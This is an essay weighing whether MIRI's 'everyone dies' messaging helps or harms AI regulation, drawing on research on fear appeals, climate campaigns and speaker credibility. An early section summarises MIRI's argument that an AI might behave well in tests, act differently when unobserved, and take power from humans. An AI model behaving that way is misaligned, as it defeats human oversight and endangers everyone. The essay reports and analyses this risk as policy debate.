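# Does Absolutist Extinction Messaging Help or Harm the Case for AI Regulation?

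## What the message says and what it is meant to achieve

Absolutist extinction messaging is the practice of telling the public that advanced AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it, without giving a probability or a reason for doubt. Campaigners who use it want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Others who fear AI think it drives away the politicians and scientists whose help any regulation will need. The two groups disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, but even people who agree on the danger can disagree about which public message will persuade people.

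The best-known source of the message is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for years on making advanced AI behave as its makers intend and had turned to policy and public communication by 2024. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown in a 2023 article in TIME. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) warn that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that they "do not mean that as hyperbole".

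MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same year, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers run faster than brains and engineers can enlarge and redesign them. A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to steer persistently towards some outcome and work around obstacles. Developers cannot reliably choose that outcome, because they grow the system through training and can check only its behaviour. Good behaviour in a test does not show what the system would do once nobody could stop it. Nearly any outcome is easier to reach with more resources and without humans who might switch the system off or build a rival to it. A system with far better technology would win the resulting conflict with humans without needing any malice, and MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site.

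Many people in AI safety accept some version of this argument but think its conclusion is much less likely. Scott Alexander, a blogger who counts himself among these moderates, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) that they see a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that AI turns on humanity catastrophically. He thinks the gap exists partly because MIRI pictures one AI going from safe to dangerous too fast for anyone to notice, while moderates expect many competing systems to improve over years, with some time to catch problems.

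The book's central sentence is less absolute than it sounds, because it is a conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares are certain about what follows if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods, but they leave open whether anyone will, and they call the situation "not hopeless". MIRI has written that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments take no aggressive action soon. In October 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares had said on a podcast that he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity does not have another decade, but that the outcome was not inevitable. His figure is lower than MIRI's, but the two are compatible, since MIRI's is about what happens if governments fail to act and his is about a date. Soares compared the position to a chess game against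 Magnus Carlsen, in which one can be sure of losing but unsure which piece will deliver mate.

Headlines have little room for this. A day later, Wilkins (2026) covered the same story for the website Futurism in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, and the full headline described Soares as "So Sure We're All Going to Die".

The message is usually compared with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. In it, the signatories call reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble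 to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice their worst concerns, and that the organisers wanted them to see how many others shared those concerns. Because the statement refers only to a "risk", people could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 98%, and Yudkowsky and Soares both signed.

### Severity, certainty and demand

An AI warning can be extreme in its severity, its certainty or its demand. Severity is how bad the predicted outcome is, with extinction at the top of the scale. Certainty is how little room for doubt the speaker leaves. Demand is what the speaker wants governments to do, from incremental regulation (limited rules on testing, reporting or incident disclosure) up to a halt. The book is extreme in all three, but a warning can be extreme in one and not the others.

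Two later statements show that they need not. The first is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). In the second, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

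| Statement | Severity | Certainty | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | No hedge, given current techniques | Worldwide ban, enforced by military strikes if necessary |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | A "risk", with no figure | A "global priority", with no policy named |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | A list of harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | Extinction is "potential" and comes last | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
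| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | AI beyond human understanding or control | A "real risk", hard to predict | Tools that would make a later slowdown possible |

The 2023 statement gives as severe a warning as possible but makes almost no specific demands. The Future of Life Institute's statement makes a huge demand based on a cautious list of worries. That demand is very close to MIRI's, since MIRI also wants a halt at least until scientists agree that superintelligence would not destroy humanity. The two demands differ mostly in their details. Alexander's summary of the book includes a treaty against further AI progress, inspections of any large collection of AI chips, a ban on research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and strikes on the data centres of states that build it anyway, even under threat of nuclear war.

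Even a statement's supporters can disagree about how to classify it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the prohibition statement, insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is a generous reading of "prohibition", and Bloomberg's headline did not adopt it. News coverage also overstated the AI employees' request. The employees had asked for the means to slow down, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported a call for the slowdown itself. Some signatories would have accepted that description. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive.

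This distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If an audience responded well to the 2023 sentence and badly to the book's, severity would not explain the difference, because both are about extinction. The book is both more certain and more demanding, so the comparison could not show which of these put people off. An experimenter would have to change one property and hold the others constant. It is less clear whether campaigners can do the same in practice, and Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, suspects that a modest demand makes a dire warning seem insincere.

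### From message to law

For a warning to lead to legislation, several things usually have to happen. People have to notice the warning (attention), think it true (belief), rank the problem high among their concerns (salience), favour a particular policy (support) and act on it, for example by contacting a representative (action). Then lawmakers have to pass a bill. This sequence is a simplification. A campaigner can persuade a senator directly, without any public involvement, and some people back a policy without believing the warning behind it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, said the book's proposals deserved serious consideration, though he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction.

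*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well enough to reach the New York Times best-seller list of 5 October 2025. But some buyers come away unconvinced, and many more people hear only the title than buy the book.

Believing the message doesn't necessarily make AI a priority when people vote, either. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), 64% of Americans agreed with that statement, which is a much weaker belief than expecting to die. Weeks later, just before the November midterm elections, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

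Voters who care a great deal about AI may want something other than a halt. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covered a poll showing that Americans had grown more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. EconoTimes cited another in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Someone with those worries might be content if the company built its data centre elsewhere, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

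The gap between support and action is the easiest to put in numbers. Hardin reports a US poll, released with the prohibition statement, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so that share is over 160 million people. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement at one point counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Even ten times that number would be less than one signature for every two hundred Americans who agree. The comparison is a little unfair, because pollsters ask people directly, whereas most of the public has probably never seen the petition. Still, agreeing with a poll question takes no effort, and a campaign that treats agreement as strength will overestimate how much pressure it can put on a legislature.

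Legislatures can fail to pass rules that most voters want. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules for AI and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. Soares wrote in 2025 that some members of Congress had praised the book in private but that none would yet endorse it publicly. In California, legislators weakened and then passed SB 1047, a bill that would more or less have required annual safety reports from AI companies, but the governor vetoed it.

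The same feature of a message can also help at one step and hurt at another. In a hypothetical case, a blunt message reaches ten million people and convinces 5% of them, while a careful one reaches one million and convinces 40%. The careful message does far better in a laboratory, where everyone reads what the experimenter gives them. Outside the laboratory, the blunt message convinces 500,000 people and the careful one 400,000. But if the blunt message also annoys the chair of the relevant committee, the careful one could still do more for the case for regulation.

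MIRI set out its version of the route in a 2024 communications strategy. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, who it expected would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would kill everyone, including their children. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their voters. But it chose not to invest in grassroots advocacy or protests, which it thought others could do better. MIRI therefore planned to put most of its effort into getting people's attention and convincing them, and to rely on other groups for much of the mobilisation (moving people from concern to action).

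Researchers are a third audience. MIRI values technical people because they can hold its arguments to a high standard, but it neither expects to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts nor thinks it has to, even though politicians often ask those experts for advice. Opponents of regulation also hear the message, and some of them dismiss anyone who expects a catastrophe as a "doomer". Alexander complains that hostile critics love to dwell on the bombing of data centres, and Soares gave them more material in the October 2026 podcast by imagining a case for air strikes on Canadian data centres.

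Supporters expect candour to succeed where diplomacy has not. MIRI thinks that the public is tired of political theatre, that ordinary bargaining would weaken a strong law until it was useless, and that only the full warning can motivate a measure as drastic as a halt. It accepts that some people will stop inviting it to meetings for a while, and it hopes to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage.

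Critics expect the message to drive away the cause's allies. Moderates, who ask for incremental regulation, think cautious wording maintains good relations with government, industry and universities, and fear that talk of certain death will ruin those relations. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* accordingly tells people to avoid hyperbole and admit what they do not know, and warns that listeners who are given no source of hope will simply feel hopeless.

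## How frightening messages change beliefs and behaviour

The Center for AI Safety warns that people who are given no source of hope will feel hopeless. Psychologists have tested predictions of this kind since the 1950s. They call a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do a fear appeal. Most of their experiments are about health, such as smoking, vaccination and sunscreen. A smaller group is about climate change, which is closer to AI risk because nobody can solve either problem alone.

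### Threat first, then efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which became one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. In this model, as described in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people who hear a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious and close, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about it.

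This second judgement, about efficacy, has two parts, which Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) keep separate in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker who is sure that quitting prevents cancer, but also sure that he will never manage to quit, has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy.

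People who think they have a workable response try to deal with the danger, while those who think they have none try to deal with their fear. Witte calls these reactions danger control and fear control. Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had already described the second kind in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises their account: frightened people may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or forget the message and play down the threat. Someone who has just heard that AI will kill everyone might change the subject, call the speaker a doomer, or decide that computers will never be that clever.

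"Everyone dies" describes a threat of the greatest possible severity. Anyone who believes it will also feel highly susceptible, because nobody is exempt and a speaker who gives no probability leaves no room for luck. Whether people believe a speaker who sounds so certain is a separate question. Self-efficacy isn't much of an obstacle, since nearly anyone can sign a petition or write to a representative. Response efficacy is a bigger obstacle, because the listener has to believe both that a halt would prevent the disaster and that one more signature would make a halt more likely.

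Suppose a reader thinks that a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 10%, and that her letter to a senator raises the chance of a halt by one in a million. (These numbers are invented.) Writing the letter lowers her own chance of being killed by AI by only one in 2.5 million, but it saves about 3,200 lives in expectation because the threat covers eight billion people. A reader who is afraid only for herself therefore has little reason to write, even though concern for everyone else would give her a very good one. Witte's model grew out of research on personal dangers, so it fits the self-interested reader better.

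Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the easier options, since they think measures much weaker than a worldwide ban would fail. A reader who accepts this, and who also thinks the United States and China will never agree to a ban, can only manage the fear. On Witte's account, then, the book's claim that the situation is "not hopeless" matters as much as the claim in its title that everyone will die.

### How well fear works

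The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. In each study, one group received a frightening message and another received a less frightening one or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

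The frightening messages worked, with an average effect of d = 0.29, meaning that the frightened group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on average. The average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. This effect is modest, but worthwhile for a campaign that reaches millions of people.

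Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one still did no harm on average. This supports a weak version of Witte's model, in which efficacy makes fear more useful, and counts against a strong version, in which fear without efficacy backfires. They also tested the old idea that a moderate scare works better than a severe one. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no worse than the moderate ones.

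So critics of absolutist messaging can't simply say that it is too scary, but they can say that leaving out a statement about efficacy is different from having no efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that people who hear nothing about efficacy fall back on their experience and existing beliefs. Everyone knows what a vaccination involves and most people assume that it works, but nobody has any experience of stopping superintelligence.

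Two studies in the 2015 data set illustrate the difference. In a study of tetanus vaccination, fear had almost the same effect without an efficacy message (d = 0.59) as with one (d = 0.52). In a study of quitting smoking, fear had no effect when the message offered little efficacy (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it offered a lot (d = 0.81). The reason may be that a tetanus jab is easy and already trusted, while quitting smoking is hard and many smokers have tried and failed. This explanation is only tentative, because the tetanus samples had fewer than fifty people each and other studies in the data set fit the pattern less well. If it is right, a halt on AI is more like quitting smoking, and frightening messages about it would need a strong efficacy message to work.

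The kind of efficacy a campaign talks about also matters. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had more influence when they explained that the recommended action would work, but telling people they were able to carry it out made no detectable difference. Their evidence isn't fully independent because they reused more than half of the 2015 sample. But it suggests that a campaign gains little from explaining how to phone a senator, and might gain more from explaining how inspectors could find large collections of AI chips and why rival governments would let them in.

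Other evidence is less favourable. A smaller meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) found no significant overall effect of fear on behaviour (d = 0.11), although it covered only eight samples. Few studies also measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, in which fear generally improved people's attitudes and intentions, but the only study that checked who got vaccinated found no difference. Even Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote both of the large meta-analyses, advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

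### Doom in climate campaigns

Climate campaigners have argued about gloomy messages for much longer than AI campaigners have. Critics of such messages often cite a 2011 experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They noted that many people believe the world is basically just and that people mostly get what they deserve. A catastrophe that will kill innocent children contradicts this belief, and the easiest way to remove the contradiction is to doubt the catastrophe. Feinberg and Willer found that dire messages made people with strong just-world beliefs more sceptical of global warming, but messages that ended with possible solutions did not.

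If the result holds for AI, it's bad news for MIRI, which stresses to policymakers that their children would die too. But the experiments were small, and researchers have since run much bigger ones.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the eleven or to a control passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven was a deliberately gloomy text with pictures, about as close to absolutist extinction messaging as climate research gets. It told readers worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

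The results depended on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy text |
|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of any intervention |
| Support for climate policy | A fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Trees earned by doing a tedious number task | An apparent fall |

The gain in sharing is impressive, but participants were offered a tip about eating less meat and dairy to share, not the gloomy text itself. Gloom apparently made them want to share information, which is useful to a campaign that needs attention. Tiredness may partly explain the fall in tree planting, since the interventions that reduced planting also took longest to complete. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem think planting a tree is futile, which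 would be another case of low response efficacy.

Policy support is the most relevant result for regulation, and no intervention changed it much. The most effective one, in which people wrote a letter for a young child to read decades later, raised support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gloomy text reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was about 65 or lower on a similar scale. Few participants were in this range, as average belief was 85.7. Doubters are probably more common with AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely. If doubters respond to AI doom as they respond to climate doom, such messages could reduce support for regulation among most of the audience.

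The climate result may not apply to AI. People who doubt climate change often have political reasons to dislike the policies in the study, which included higher taxes on fuel and meat. AI hasn't split American voters along party lines in the same way, and a ban on superintelligence would not raise food prices. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may also gladly support a law to prevent it, whereas a person who is 90% sure that climate change isn't real has little reason to pay a carbon tax.

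A more recent experiment measured outcomes that matter more to a political campaign. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Feinberg and Willer, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. The researchers asked participants to sign petitions, join newsletters, donate money and write to their representatives, and delivered the letters. In one of the most effective interventions, they described successful climate campaigns and told participants that taking part would make them happier. This raised public advocacy, such as joining groups and committing to marches, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6.

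Another intervention listed rising seas, droughts and heat waves, explained that the poor would suffer most, and offered possible solutions. Under Witte's theory it should have done very well, because it combined threat with efficacy. Goldwert and colleagues report that it was comparatively weak, and conclude that efficacy works better alongside positive emotions than alongside fear. The two texts differed in many other ways, including the appeal to injustice, so emotion may not explain the gap. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that campaigners can frighten people as much as they like if they end with a hopeful paragraph.

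An appeal to patriotism, which presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life, was the most effective message for getting people to write to their representatives. It raised the odds of writing by 27%. In the control group 41% of people wrote a letter, so the increase implies a rate of about 47% among those who saw the appeal.

### Telling people what to do

Supporters of blunt messaging have better evidence from a field trial on Facebook. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement known for blocking roads, to reach more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Users saw one of several advertisements for a local talk. Some advertisements asked politely for support and others told people to act. The researchers also varied the picture, which showed a protest, a flood or a diverse group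 of people.

Shreedhar (2026) reports in *Tell, don't ask* that instructions worked better than requests, especially with a picture of a flood. The most effective wording was Extinction Rebellion's usual "don't stand by idly", even though people in focus groups had mostly said they would prefer the polite version. Asking people which AI message they like may therefore not settle which one works, since someone who finds "everyone dies" off-putting may still click on it.

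Shreedhar's explanation is that the tone of a request has to match the situation. If someone tells you there's a flood but only asks whether you would perhaps consider helping, you start to doubt the warning. Soares makes almost the same argument about AI. He suspects that a modest demand makes a dire warning seem insincere, and the trial is some evidence that he is right.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the absolutist message as a whole. The researchers varied how firmly the advertisements told people to act, not whether they described doom as certain or possible. The action was also tiny, since users only had to click for information about a talk in their own city. Extinction Rebellion gave people an urgent instruction they could follow in a second, and an AI campaigner who wants a treaty has to find an equivalent. Climate campaigners can also show photographs of floods, while AI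 campaigners have no comparable images of extinction.

Few people clicked, too. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, notes that the best combination of words and picture got clicks from only about 2% of users in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two. She adds that some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices. Shreedhar agrees that the trial can't show whether anyone turned up. The trial measured attention and perhaps a little interest, and even critics expect blunt messages to do well at those steps.

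### Do people reject reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand AI regulation but think that talk of extinction is a poor way to achieve this. They base this view partly on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people protect themselves from it by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention but lead most of them to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

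This is a very strong claim, and the theory behind it is poorly supported. In the classic experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something else. According to the theory, those who wrote about death will then defend their worldview more fiercely, for example by preferring an essay that praises their country to one that criticises it. In a project called Many Labs 4, psychologists at many universities repeated one of the best-known of these experiments and did not find the effect, whether or not the theory's proponents had advised on the procedure. Some of those proponents dispute how the team analysed its data, but an effect that appears only under one analysis is weak evidence that most people cannot take in a warning.

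The failed replication concerns patriotism and essays, so it doesn't show whether people find death reminders unpleasant, which they could do without becoming more patriotic. The 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns persuasive messages. In 89 of its 248 samples, the message explicitly used the word "death". Terror management theorists predict that such messages work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought away. They also predict that mentioning death helps when the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem and hurts when it means giving up something that does, such as tanning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of these predictions.

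These messages warned that smoking or drunk driving could kill you, not that everyone will die. Extinction may set off a reaction that a health leaflet does not, but Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though its subject was death on an enormous scale. They reply that people in 1983 could relate to the film because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This is reasonable, but it concedes most of the argument from terror management. If people can face mass death when it feels real to them, then the difficulty with AI is that the threat feels unreal.

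Trippenbach and colleagues give other reasons for that difficulty that don't depend on fear of death. They argue that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives and underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. They also tested messages about AI directly, and those about extinction did badly, but that result doesn't show which psychological mechanism caused it.

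### From health choices to laws

Most of the evidence on fear comes from studies of people's decisions about their own health. A woman who reads a frightening leaflet about breast cancer can book a screening, which protects her whether or not anyone else books one. A law against superintelligence protects her only if enough other people want it and governments enforce it. This makes it harder to establish response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action will work, for AI. Climate action also depends on other people, and the climate studies have more mixed results than the health studies.

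On the other hand, supporting a law is easier than quitting smoking. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for habits, and signing a petition or answering a pollster is a one-time action. Fear might therefore be fairly effective at building support for AI regulation but bad at producing activists who still phone their representatives two years later. Hardly any of the evidence covers such a long period. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and detected no remaining effect on advocacy, but only a quarter of them replied, so the test was too weak to show whether the effect had disappeared.

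Most of the health studies also concern a threat that the audience already accepts. Few smokers doubt that smoking causes cancer, and a frightening message reminds them of it. An AI campaigner has to establish that the threat exists before fear of it can have any effect, and someone who finds the argument unconvincing will be unmoved whether or not the message is frightening. Campaigners can easily mistake this indifference for fear control and conclude that their critics are in denial. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they don't measure fear directly, and only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis included a direct measure of how afraid people were.

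Finally, the participants were young members of the public, with an average age of about 23 in the 2015 meta-analysis. MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers, and Witte's model predicts a different response from them. A voter who hears that everyone will die can do very little about it, but a senator can introduce a bill, hold a hearing or press the president to open talks with China. The same message could leave the voter feeling helpless and give the senator a reason to act, provided the senator believes it and thinks a halt could work.

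## How certainty affects a speaker's credibility

Whether a senator believes a warning depends partly on how sure the speaker sounds. Campaigners disagree about whether sounding certain earns them trust or makes them look like cranks. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on a similar question, mostly about witnesses and people who give advice.

### Soares's argument for speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that many people who fear AI undermine themselves by sounding embarrassed. He says listeners are very good at reading social cues, so if a speaker acts as if it's shameful to believe that AI will kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful too. They are more likely to take the danger seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. He adds that she has no reason to apologise for the view as if it were fringe, because Nobel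 laureates and the heads of AI companies also see a real problem.

Embarrassed speakers also tend to raise a smaller worry instead of the one that troubles them most. Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak openly to an elected official. The most serious worry they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares thinks that raising lesser worries wastes such meetings and that listeners can often tell when a speaker is holding something back.

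Soares's main evidence is the reception of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, Shanahan gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. That is a good result for a book with that title, but most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. No comparison group read a more cautious draft, so the praise can't show that bluntness impressed the readers. A commenter on Soares's post raised a similar objection to the dinner story, which is evidence of which beliefs an official was willing to hear but not of how best to express them.

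### Courage, confidence and certainty

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem. Confidence is a matter of manner, such as speaking in a steady voice and not apologizing. A speaker can have both without being certain about the outcome. For example, a woman who calmly tells a senator that there is a one in ten chance of AI killing his children is courageous and confident but far from certain. A speaker can also be confident and certain without being courageous, for example by announcing in a booming voice that AI will definitely change the job market.

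Soares says he is recommending courage. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash, and he thinks a speaker can be courageous while telling senators that they don't have to agree. His critics think his advice to treat the danger as obvious blurs the distinction between courage and overconfidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected that people are more comfortable when a speaker understands what they already believe. If a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, he argued, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is just an ideologue, and they won't feel free to ask for the reasons behind the claim. Shlegeris would state his concerns plainly but signal which ones are harder to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that it might want to take our stuff.

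Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He suspected that people in AI safety spend so long arguing about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure about everything when a politician asks. They could instead talk about their shared view that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that many people make this mistake. Another commenter, who takes the 25% view, said they couldn't honestly just tell people to stop, because a badly designed halt might make matters worse. They compared doing so to Iranian leftists confidently calling for the end of the Shah's regime and then getting something they had not wanted.

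Much of this dispute comes from confusing courage with certainty. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 25% can be as courageous as someone who puts it at 90%. One commenter who rejects the book's title still endorsed Soares's advice about shame. So that advice doesn't support leaving out probabilities. Defenders of absolutist messaging must also argue that certainty itself persuades people.

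### When certainty helps and when it backfires

Paul Price and Eric Stone found some support for that claim in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that when he gave stocks a 70% chance of rising, about 70% of them rose. The other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought he knew more. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people credit a confident adviser with more correct judgments "even when that is not the case". Psychologists call this tendency the confidence heuristic.

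Speakers who sound certain can lose their credibility advantage after a visible mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave 48 students a courtroom transcript. The students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But when the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the sure witness less credible.

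*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a second experiment, in which 103 participants heard two witnesses disagree about a car accident and at first believed the confident one. They switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident. This result is more worrying for campaigners, because one who is certain about extinction might lose an audience in the same way by being equally certain about some minor fact and getting it wrong.

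MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that credibility depends on calibration, not on confidence or accuracy alone. This is a problem for people who predict extinction, because listeners can't check their record as they could a weather forecaster's. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to confirm the prediction. Listeners therefore have to judge AI campaigners by their other claims.

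Overconfidence is less likely to hurt a speaker's credibility when it is shown through manner than when it is stated. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their overconfidence with people who showed it through behaviour such as tone of voice. Both groups made a better first impression than cautious people. After participants learned how badly they had performed, those who had stated their confidence fell behind the cautious people, while those who had only shown it stayed ahead. The exception was when the confident manner was clearly tied to a specific claim that proved false. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since it is hard to hold someone to a tone of voice. A claim made in a book's title is much harder to deny.

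### Hedging with numbers and hedging with words

Critics of absolutist messaging have better evidence from experiments that separate the speaker's confidence from the certainty of the advice. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons did this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Many of the participants predicted the results of sports games after hearing from an adviser. They thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but". However, they rated advisers who gave a probability, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, at least as highly as those who simply said the Cubs would win. When participants had to choose between certain and uncertain advice, they more often chose the uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), the only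 hedge participants disliked from a confident adviser was "probably".

The same researchers later measured whether people follow uncertain advice, which matters more to a campaigner than whether they like it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, people made their own forecast, saw an adviser's best guess and chose which of the two to submit for a cash bonus. They chose the adviser's guess about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The effect is small and several of the studies did not clearly detect it, but it is the opposite of what the confidence heuristic predicts.

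Vague statements of uncertainty reduce trust more than numerical ranges do. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had people read short texts about subjects such as British unemployment and the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave a single figure, some added a range, and some added a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across four experiments with 4,249 participants, the range slightly reduced trust in the figure (d = −0.15) and made almost no difference to trust in its source. The sentence reduced both more (d = −0.55 and −0.21). Among 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website, a range made no detectable difference to trust. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that a vague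 admission of uncertainty made information seem less trustworthy than a range did.

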